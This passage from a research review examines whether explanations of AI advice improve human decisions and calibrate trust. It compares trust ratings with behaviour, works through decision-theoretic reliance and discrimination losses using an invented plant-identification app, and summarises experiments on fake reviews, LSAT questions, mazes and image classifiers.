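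They concluded that trust ratings may not predict performance. But the ratings do seem to have matched people's willingness to follow the AI. Since the questions were yes-or-no, the table implies that people agreed with about 74% of the advice when they saw the ingredients and 68% when they saw similar plates. The ratings did not reflect discrimination, which was better with similar plates (a *d′* of about 1.10, compared with 0.83). Ratings and performance can also rise together. Compared with advice alone, either explanation raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%.

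Interviews can also mislead. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made people pay more attention to the explanations.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between scores on trust scales and following the AI's recommendations. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in following the recommendations. Even a strong correlation would not be evidence of calibration, because it would also appear if trusting people followed all the advice, right or wrong, and distrustful people rejected all of it.

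Satisfaction ratings are a worse guide to whether an explanation helps people. Two studies compared actionable explanations, which give users something they can apply, with "placebic" ones, which look like reasons but have no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that actionable explanations significantly improved people's performance, but the closing survey showed no significant differences between actionable explanations, placebic ones and none at all. A team that relied on the survey could easily have chosen placebic explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where an AI agent taught people about Social Security choices, satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results.

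### Why the system's quality has to vary

Suppose that a trust questionnaire is perfectly valid, and that hikers' average trust in the plant app rises from 4.5 to 5.2 when the designer adds the overlay. The app is still right about 80 of every 100 shrubs. Nobody can say whether 5.2 is closer than 4.5 to the trust it deserves, because no point on the scale corresponds to being right 80% of the time. (The faultless chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment averaged 4.57.)

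Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that an increase in trust is therefore meaningless unless researchers know how trustworthy the system is. Like Jacovi and colleagues, he recommends varying its real quality, for example by adding random errors to a good model's answers. The simplest version has four conditions, a good and a bad model each with and without the explanation, and the quantity of interest is

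(trust in good model − trust in bad model, with explanation) − (trust in good model − trust in bad model, without explanation).

An explanation that raises trust equally in both models scores zero, and one that helps people tell the models apart scores above zero.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that fit this pattern, with feedback in place of an explanation. Students discussed four questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On a fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time, so its past record could affect students' decisions but did not predict whether it was right. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in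 another. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation.

| | Model with a perfect record | Model that had always been wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with feedback | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Rating, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Followed on the fifth question, with feedback | 95% | 61% | 34 points |
| Followed on the fifth question, without feedback | 90% | 89% | 1 point |

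Feedback widened the gap in ratings by 1 point and the gap in behaviour by 33 percentage points. These figures compare two experiments run at different times, but a third, which assigned feedback at random, also found that people's reliance followed the model's record only when they had feedback. A result like this would support a claim that an explanation calibrates trust.

The table also shows how far ratings and behaviour can diverge. Students with feedback gave the consistently wrong model a rating of only 2.5, yet 61% of them adopted its answer. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question on which the student was very unsure. Students also rated the model after getting feedback on that question, so they had more evidence than when they decided whether to follow it. Without feedback, ratings were sometimes more sensitive than behaviour. Students estimated that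 the model with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to follow it.

Researchers also need to report results separately for each model. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people use two loan-approval models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. But these averages combine the two models, so they do not show whether the explanation raised trust more in the more accurate one. Sunny also observed that people accepted the less accurate model more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which is evidence against calibration. Both results are uncertain because the study spread only 15 people over four explanation conditions.

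If hikers give only one rating at the end of a session, this design can show that they distinguish a good app from a bad one, but even a well-run version can't show that they can tell which of the good app's answers are wrong. To test that, researchers would need to collect a rating after each answer and include some answers they know are wrong. It would also help to ask hikers how many of the app's next 100 answers they expect to be right, because researchers can compare that number directly with the app's accuracy.

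### What self-reports are good for

Behaviour shows whether people use a system, but often not why. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to study how students choose between AI and human experts. The students were sceptical of the AI's competence, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it had social advantages over asking a person. Someone who saw only the usage data might have concluded that the students trusted the AI too much and added a warning about its accuracy, which they already doubted. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust.

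Self-reports can also show why people use an explanation, whereas a log of clicks would show only that they used it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the evidence tended to trust the system less, and one participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Trust ratings are most useful when researchers also measure behaviour. Miller describes an experiment on human control of robot swarms in which Hussein and others varied the system's reliability, asked participants at intervals how much they trusted it, and recorded how much they relied on it. Such data let researchers estimate how much of the effect of reliability on reliance is due to changes in trust. If an explanation changed what people did without changing their trust, for example, it may have made the answers easier to check.

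Some goals are themselves attitudes. A hospital may want to know whether nurses would accept a new tool, or a bank whether customers feel it gave them adequate reasons for refusing a loan. A validated questionnaire measures these attitudes directly, and the answers are useful even if the system's accuracy doesn't vary. Miller adds that an explanation would be undesirable if it made people rely more on a system they still felt they couldn't trust.

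## Formal analysis: how much an explanation could help

Behavioural scores and questionnaires measure what people do and feel, but they don't show how well anyone could have done with the same information. If an explanation raises accuracy by two points, that may be nearly all of the possible improvement or a small part of it. Formal analysis estimates the possible improvement by calculating a rational benchmark, the best score an ideal decision-maker could expect from the same information.

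### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* looks at cases where a person and an AI give different answers. It imagines an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and must adopt one of them. The framework uses these quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliance level | The share of disagreements in which the decision-maker adopts the AI's answer |
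| Rational baseline | The better of two fixed policies: always adopt the AI's answer, or always adopt the person's |
| Rational benchmark | The score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses case by case |
| Reliance loss | Points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely |
| Discrimination loss | Points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases |

To separate the two losses, the framework calculates a further score: the best an ideal decision-maker could do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. If *R* is the benchmark, *R*₀ the baseline, *R*ₘ this restricted score and *B* the person's actual score, then

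reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀) and discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

Both losses are therefore fractions of what a decision-maker could gain by choosing case by case.

Suppose a hiker and the plant app disagree about 100 shrubs. The app is correct for 90% of the 50 shrubs with clear photographs and 30% of the 50 with blurry ones. The question is yes-or-no, so the hiker is right whenever the app is wrong. Always following the app gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct answers and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal decision-maker would follow the app on the clear photographs and the hiker on the blurry ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers at a reliance level of 50%.

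A real hiker who follows the app on 70% of each kind of photograph gets 54 right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the app 70 times would do so on all 50 clear photographs and 20 of the blurry ones, and would expect 72 correct answers. The hiker's reliance loss is (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 54) / 20 = 0.9. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the hiker does worse than the baseline.

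The framework defines over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This hiker over-relies by that definition, following the app 70% of the time instead of 50%, and a designer might respond by adding a warning. But if the warning makes the hiker follow the app on 50% of each kind of photograph, the score falls to 50, even though the reliance level is now ideal.

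| | Follows on clear photos | Follows on blurry photos | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hiker | 70% | 70% | 70% | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After a blunt warning | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| After a useful explanation | 90% | 50% | 70% | 66 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Always follows the app | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

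The useful explanation adds 12 points without changing the reliance level, because the hiker now follows more of the app's good advice and less of its bad advice. A hiker who always follows the app has no discrimination loss, even without telling good advice from bad, because there is only one way to follow 100 answers out of 100. A small discrimination loss is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the person accepts some advice and rejects some.

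The framework also differs from count-based scores in that it does not penalize errors that were unavoidable given the information available. The ideal decision-maker in the example follows 5 wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones. A count-based score would record 20 errors, but nobody could have avoided them by looking only at how clear the photographs were. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates its objection to grading by outcome with two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, and no lender could have predicted which would default.

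### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because that reasoner could compute the same explanation. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot make it more informative. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs doesn't need the prediction either.

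The result covers highlighted features, similar examples and counterfactuals, as long as a fixed procedure generates them from the case and the prediction. It does not cover a written rationale that quotes a field guide, because the quote gives the hiker evidence that was not in the photograph. An explanation could also reveal something new if the app used the phone's location and the hiker didn't know where the photograph was taken.

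The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how leaf shapes, photographs and predictions relate to poison oak, which no real person does. If one of the covered explanations helps someone, it must compensate for a human limitation. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Some people extract only part of the information in a case, and highlighted words may make that information easier to extract. Others have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right. A person who knows nothing about the subject or the model has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. To help that person, an explanation would have to state something about the answer directly, such as the probability that it is correct.

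Guo and colleagues then define three values. The figures for the plant app are invented: half of the shrubs are poison oak, hikers who see the app's answer identify 80 of every 100 shrubs correctly, and adding an overlay raises this to 84. An ideal reasoner with the photograph would identify 95 correctly.

| Value | Definition | Plant app |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal reasoner who has the inputs, minus the best fixed choice made without looking at any case | 95 − 50 = 45 |
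| Human-complementary | Ideal reasoner who has the inputs, minus an ideal reasoner who knows only what people decided without the explanation | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation, minus people without it | 84 − 80 = 4 |

The overlay's four points are 9% of the theoretic value but 27% of the human-complementary value, which excludes what hikers could already do. The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. It shows whether there is anything to gain from looking closely at each case in a task, and Guo and colleagues recommend checking this before testing any design on people.

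Researchers can also estimate how much an ideal reasoner would learn from a particular explanation. In one example, the task was to decide from a chest X-ray whether to test a patient further for heart dysfunction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline score. Similar examples carried more information about the disease than highlighted features did, but none of the four designs added much to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues inferred those decisions from radiology reports using a set of rules. A designer would know from these results that the explanations contained little the doctors had missed, so an explanation could help mainly by making doctors look at the X-ray differently.

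### Fake hotel reviews: a gain mostly from following more advice

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple text classifier correctly labeled about 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each participant judged 20 reviews with one of several kinds of assistance, and each condition had 80 participants.

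Some participants saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words, without the AI's answer. This improved accuracy slightly, and participants seem to have drawn partly on patterns in the three training reviews. The larger effects appeared when people saw the AI's answer:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer with similar examples | 69.7% |
| AI's answer with a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
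| AI's answer with a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Lai and Tan saw a trade-off between accuracy and human agency. Telling people that the machine was 87% accurate improved their decisions but also made them much more likely to follow its answers. Showing a heatmap had a similar effect without any statement of accuracy, so Lai and Tan suggested it as a way to improve performance while leaving people more control. They also concluded that people could "somewhat" tell when the machine was right, because people in every condition followed its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones.

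Two of their results weaken that reading. Of the five conditions that included the AI's answer, only the one with the stated accuracy and the one with a heatmap of random words showed a statistically significant difference between following right and wrong answers. Random highlights also made people follow the AI more. People followed 73.4% of its answers with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one. Much of the heatmap's effect did not depend on which words it highlighted.

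By a rough calculation, little of the improvement in accuracy required people to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Under the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, people who blindly follow 78.7% of the answers from an AI that is 87% accurate should be right 71.2% of the time. The heatmap group scored 72.5%. The group that saw only the AI's answer scored 61.9%, and given some tendency to follow right answers more than wrong ones, it can have followed at most about 66% of the advice. The higher rate of following therefore accounts for at least 9 of the 10.6 points that the heatmap added.

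In a second experiment, Lai and Tan falsely told people that the classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people who saw the 50% figure, which is no better than guessing on this task, followed the AI more than people who saw no figure. When the message added that the machine was "correct 5 out of 10 times", the effect disappeared. People apparently treated the bare percentage as a recommendation.

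*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed the main experiment. The rational baseline was to follow the AI every time, and people performed worse than that in every condition. They rejected the AI's advice so often that, in almost every condition, they would have stayed below the baseline even if they had chosen ideally which answers to reject. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, because unaided people knew so little that combining their answers with the AI's could add little. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether an explanation can produce complementary performance.

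The reanalysis also compared the heatmap with stated accuracy. Reliance losses were similar, but people who saw the accuracy figure had a smaller discrimination loss. The paper suggests that people learned something from the figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. That can't fully explain the difference, because an overall figure doesn't show which answers are wrong. The figure may have helped people decide when their own doubts were strong enough to act on.

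Guo and colleagues estimated the behavioural value of the explanations, meaning the gain in accuracy over the AI's answer alone:

| | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

They conclude that all three reliably improved decisions, and connect this to how poorly people judged the reviews without explanations. This is correct about accuracy, but there is no reason to think that a design that highlights random words calibrates trust, and it achieved about 70% of the real heatmap's gain. When the AI is much better than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it more will have a positive behavioural value.

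### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues designed the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) to remove this advantage. They matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people, and recruited 1,626 participants online, keeping about 100 per condition after screening. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. In the third task, participants answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test (LSAT), and the AI answered 65% correctly. Participants received feedback after every answer, and on the review tasks they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

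The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw one of these explanations:

- Highlighted words, or a short argument on the LSAT questions, supporting the AI's answer.
- Support for both of the AI's two most likely answers.
- An adaptive explanation, which supported one answer when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

For the reviews, some people saw an adaptive explanation with phrases that a researcher, rather than the software, had chosen. A researcher prepared all the LSAT arguments because no automated method produced good ones.

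Every group that worked with the AI was more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for example, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation for the AI's answer scored 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's answers and confidence.

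Bansal and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance, concluding that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the book reviews the AI got wrong were easy for unaided people, so participants may have known enough to notice obvious errors and become more sceptical instead of being persuaded.

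The adaptive explanation lowered agreement when the AI was unsure, as intended, but did not improve accuracy. Disagreeing with a doubtful answer helps only if the person can find a better one. People also had to catch the AI's confident mistakes, but in those cases the adaptive design gave them only an argument for the AI's answer. Participants were more likely to find the researcher's explanations useful than the software's (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews), but they did no better with them.

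The two reanalyses cover different parts of this experiment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* used only the LSAT questions. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which agrees with the original diagnosis. However, the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all of the shortfall from the benchmark was discrimination loss. If that is right, a warning that made people generally less trusting would have achieved little, because they needed help working out which answers to reject.

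Guo and colleagues used only the beer and book reviews. The behavioural values of the four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The lowest was for showing support for both answers on the beer reviews, where the confidence interval was entirely below zero. Almost none of the explanations contained information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and Guo and colleagues say that a check beforehand would have predicted the result.

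That claim needs some care, since they made the calculation after the result was known. The random heatmap is also a problem for this kind of prediction, because it gave people no useful information about a hotel review but still raised accuracy by about 0.07. It did so by making people more likely to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. On the beer and book reviews, the AI was about as good as the people, so persuading them to follow it more often could do little to improve accuracy. The difference between 0.10 in one experiment and roughly zero in the other reflects the gap in skill between people and AI at least as much as the quality of the explanations.

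### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the Bansal study, later proposed a general reason for such failures. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They compare their example, a path drawn through a maze, to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Even in the maze, a path can prove only that there is a way out, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another route.

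Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures people when it should not. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a person may then reject the answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

The same explanation format can work on one task and fail on another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative.

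To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, people achieved it without the explanation too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and what counts as verifiable is partly a matter of judgement. Testing a prediction made in advance would provide stronger evidence, and they offer one for an AI that recommends one of three maze exits as the closest. They predict that drawing the path to that exit will not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

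If people can easily verify answers, even a poor AI can be useful. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Assuming the AI's successes are unrelated to the person's own, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% by accepting those answers and working out the rest, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

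Guo and colleagues object that verifiability is not a general requirement. An explanation can help without revealing whether a particular answer is right, because people can combine it with other things they know. For example, a statement that the model is unreliable may lead a doctor to give more weight to what the patient said.

The 100 disagreements between the hiker and the app support this objection. Telling hikers that the app does badly on blurry photographs doesn't let them verify any single answer. But a hiker who uses this information perfectly goes from 60 correct answers to 80, beating both the app and their own unaided judgement on these shrubs. Fok and Weld themselves mention experienced photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know the camera gets the exposure wrong there.

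Verifiability is therefore better seen as one strong way for an explanation to help, not the only way. This is consistent with the proof about ideal reasoners, who wouldn't need the path through the maze because they have unlimited time and skill. The path helps real people because they find mazes hard. If a design neither makes answers checkable nor reveals when the AI tends to fail, both arguments give little reason to expect it to improve discrimination.

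### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

A hiker and an app may both judge a shrub by its three leaflets. If the hiker treats the app's answer as an independent second opinion, the hiker counts the same evidence twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models its effect on yes-or-no decisions.

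In their model, a person and an AI each have a collection of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The capabilities τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the person's and the AI's clues are, and a decision-maker with capability τ who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by adding up

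(own evidence) + β × (AI's evidence),

where evidence is measured in log-odds. Kong and colleagues call β trust, although it describes how much weight people give the AI's evidence and not an attitude. A β of 1 takes the evidence at face value, and a lower β discounts it.

A weak AI can make such a person less accurate. This happens when λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability is below

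τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β.

For example, if the overlap is 90%, a person who gives the AI full weight does worse than they would alone unless the AI has at least 80% of their capability. If the person halves the weight, the threshold falls to 60%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who estimate a quantity instead of answering yes or no. Its formula for their expected loss implies the same threshold at full weight, if the person's prior knowledge counts as part of their capability.

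Discounting the AI can therefore be protective, and the amount of trust that maximises accuracy depends on the person, the AI and the task. It follows from the ideal weights in the model that a person who ignores the overlap would do best with

β = τ_H (1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A).

With an overlap of 50%, the best β is about 0.67 if the AI has half the person's capability, 1 if the two are equal and 2 if the AI has 1.5 times the person's capability. A design that led everyone to take the AI's evidence at face value (β = 1) would be ideal only when the two are equal. However, small errors in β reduce accuracy only slightly. When the AI is 1.5 times as capable, raising β from 1 to 2 improves accuracy by only about 0.3 points, while lowering it to 0.25 reduces accuracy by more than 2 points.

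Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again with help from one of two language models. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would. People who worked with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People who worked with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

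When a person and the AI disagreed, the researchers then replaced the person's final choice with the answer more likely to be right, according to a rule that used only the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule improved accuracy by 2.6 points for GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than the real people for Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that people did better than the rule with Llama because they could read its answers and judge its reasoning. This is indirect evidence that the content of a response can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though the experiment did not vary the explanations.

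In the model, an answer, a probability and a written rationale all convey the AI's evidence equally well, so it cannot be used to compare explanation designs. It does suggest that an explanation could help by revealing shared evidence. For example, an overlay on the leaflets might show the hiker that the app is using a clue the hiker has already counted. This would reduce correlation neglect only if people noticed the overlap and adjusted for it. Many people would find it natural to take the shared clue as confirmation instead.

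### What the calculations assume

All of these analyses require someone to rate how good each outcome is. Most of the examples count every mistake equally, but suppose a rash from poison oak is ten times as bad as a needless detour. A hiker should then avoid any shrub with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being poison oak. If the app calls a clearly photographed shrub harmless and the hiker disagrees, there is still a 10% chance that it is poison oak (assuming the app is equally reliable whichever answer it gives), so the ideal hiker now overrules the app where following it used to be right. On a blurry photograph, the hiker should follow the app's warning even if it has only a 30% chance of being correct. When the hiker and the app disagree, the best policy is therefore to treat the shrub as poison oak, regardless of the quality of the photograph.

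Real data can also lead to different conclusions under different payoffs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others (2021) in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. With help from an AI, they beat the unaided human score on the probabilities but only matched it on the yes-or-no answers. When people can't agree on the payoffs, Guo and colleagues propose reporting the lowest value an explanation has across a wide range of them. This keeps researchers from choosing payoffs that favour an explanation, but it may lead them to reject one that works well for the decision people face.

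The analyses also need a correct answer for every case, so Bansal and colleagues chose reviews whose sentiment was unambiguous. Many uses of AI, such as career advice or essay feedback, have no agreed answer to score against. The 2024 framework also requires its ideal decision-maker to pick either the person's answer or the AI's, although someone forecasting a house price could sensibly settle on a figure between the two.

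The benchmark is an estimate, and it can be far too high. Almost every hotel review has a unique text, so a calculation that treats each text as its own category assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer to each one. This is overfitting, because the result depends on the particular reviews in the data and not on a pattern that would hold for new ones. The calculation therefore gives an upper bound on the benchmark, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses this upper bound in its main results. With only 20 LSAT questions, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which side was right on each question, which inflates the discrimination loss of real people, who had never seen the questions before. The paper repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and found that discrimination loss was still the main source of error. This makes the conclusion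 more credible, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

Guo and colleagues group similar cases from the start and require the ideal reasoner to do almost as well on data held back from the calculation. However, a coarse category can hide details that a careful reader would use. People who see the full text may then know more than the ideal reasoner, so the benchmark is no longer an upper limit on their performance. Strictly, participants should see the same simplified cases that the calculation uses, but few real products would present cases that way. People may also have information that the dataset lacks, such as a doctor's impression of a patient. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether human decisions improve the ideal reasoner's predictions, and include those decisions in the benchmark if they do.

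## Experiments on explanations of a model's predictions

The formal arguments suggest that an explanation can improve decisions if it makes answers easy to check or shows when the AI tends to fail. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to groups that get the same advice with different explanations. Most of these experiments test explanations that come from the model's own calculations, such as highlighted features, similar examples and rules. The participants are usually members of the public who sign up online.

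### When an explanation makes checking easy

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

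Earlier researchers had often attributed over-reliance on AI to mental shortcuts that explanations trigger. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. A larger reward for right answers should also reduce it.

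| What varied | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Answer alone or with a drawn path, in small, medium and large mazes | The path clearly reduced over-reliance only in large mazes |
| Difficulty of the explanation | 340, half of them new | Drawn path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | More over-reliance with written directions |
| Visibility of the mistake | 286, of whom 31 were new | Path that stopped or turned blue at the wall, and the earlier designs | Nobody followed a wrong answer when the path turned blue |
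| Reward | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze solved | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| Value of the explanation | 76 | Pay that people would give up to see the explanation | More for medium mazes than small ones, and more for drawn paths than written directions |

The path helped substantially in large mazes. If the published estimates are differences in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of following a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. The reward experiment found a similar benefit with new participants. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people were also more accurate in large mazes when they saw the path, so it did more than make them reject advice indiscriminately.

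It is less certain that the benefit depends on the difficulty of the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too, but did not find a clear one. In small mazes, the estimated benefit was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −1.7 to 2.2, which includes the 1.74 they found in large mazes. People rarely followed wrong answers in small mazes, so there was little over-reliance to reduce. The result for the blue path is also preliminary, because only 15 people saw it and each faced three wrong answers.

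The main limitation is that the explanations were perfect. The path always contained enough information to find the visible error in a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not provide such explanations, and that users cannot necessarily tell from common kinds of highlighting whether a prediction is true. They also tried to keep trust from varying, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was. The experiments therefore support a claim about reliance rather than trust, for one kind of explanation on a task where people can check the answer.

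### Explanations that show only what influenced the AI

Explanations of ordinary image classifiers are much harder to check. In Casolin and colleagues' bird-identification experiment, no explanation beat advice alone. The highlights marked the pixels that contributed most to the AI's answer, and the similar examples were the two training photographs that the model had processed most like the new one.

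The second part of that experiment suggests why the examples didn't help. Participants guessed the AI's answers for four new photographs from the explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had named, people guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often with examples than with highlights. The examples therefore helped people predict the AI's answer, but in the main task, people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

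These results are compatible because knowing what an AI will answer is different from knowing whether it is right. If the AI mistakes one sparrow species for another, the photographs it retrieves will probably show birds of the wrong species that look very much like the one in question. A user could find them convincing because of the same resemblance that led to the AI's mistake.

An explanation can also be wrong, whether or not the advice is right. Casolin and colleagues describe another bird experiment, by Morrison and others, which varied the correctness of both the explanations and the advice. Examples that disagreed with the AI's answer were especially deceptive, perhaps because people took them as a sign of whether to trust the AI instead of using them to check the answer. Experts were more easily misled when the examples matched a wrong answer. A test of an explanation design therefore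 needs cases where a good explanation accompanies wrong advice and where a bad explanation accompanies right advice. If every explanation in the test is correct, the results may not apply to a product whose explanations are sometimes wrong.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that an explanation can help and harm the same person at once. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. About half also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right about only half the cars. On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so following the advice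 lowered their accuracy.

Participants then rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to relate these ratings to the harmful switches:

| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Direct, with the other two ratings held constant | −0.26 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
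| Through a sense that the AI was responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

They conclude that transparency encourages people to examine the advice but also leads them to trust the AI's competence and hand over responsibility, which more than cancels the benefit.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives only weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not randomly assign how transparent the AI seemed to each person. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent and responsible because they had often followed it. The negative direct effect appears only after the statistical model adjusts for two ratings closely related to transparency. Without the adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches.

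The randomised comparison is easier to interpret. People who saw explanations made an average of about 0.3 more harmful switches each (standard error about 0.2) and fewer than 0.1 more helpful ones, as calculated from the published correlations. This is compatible with modest harm or no effect.

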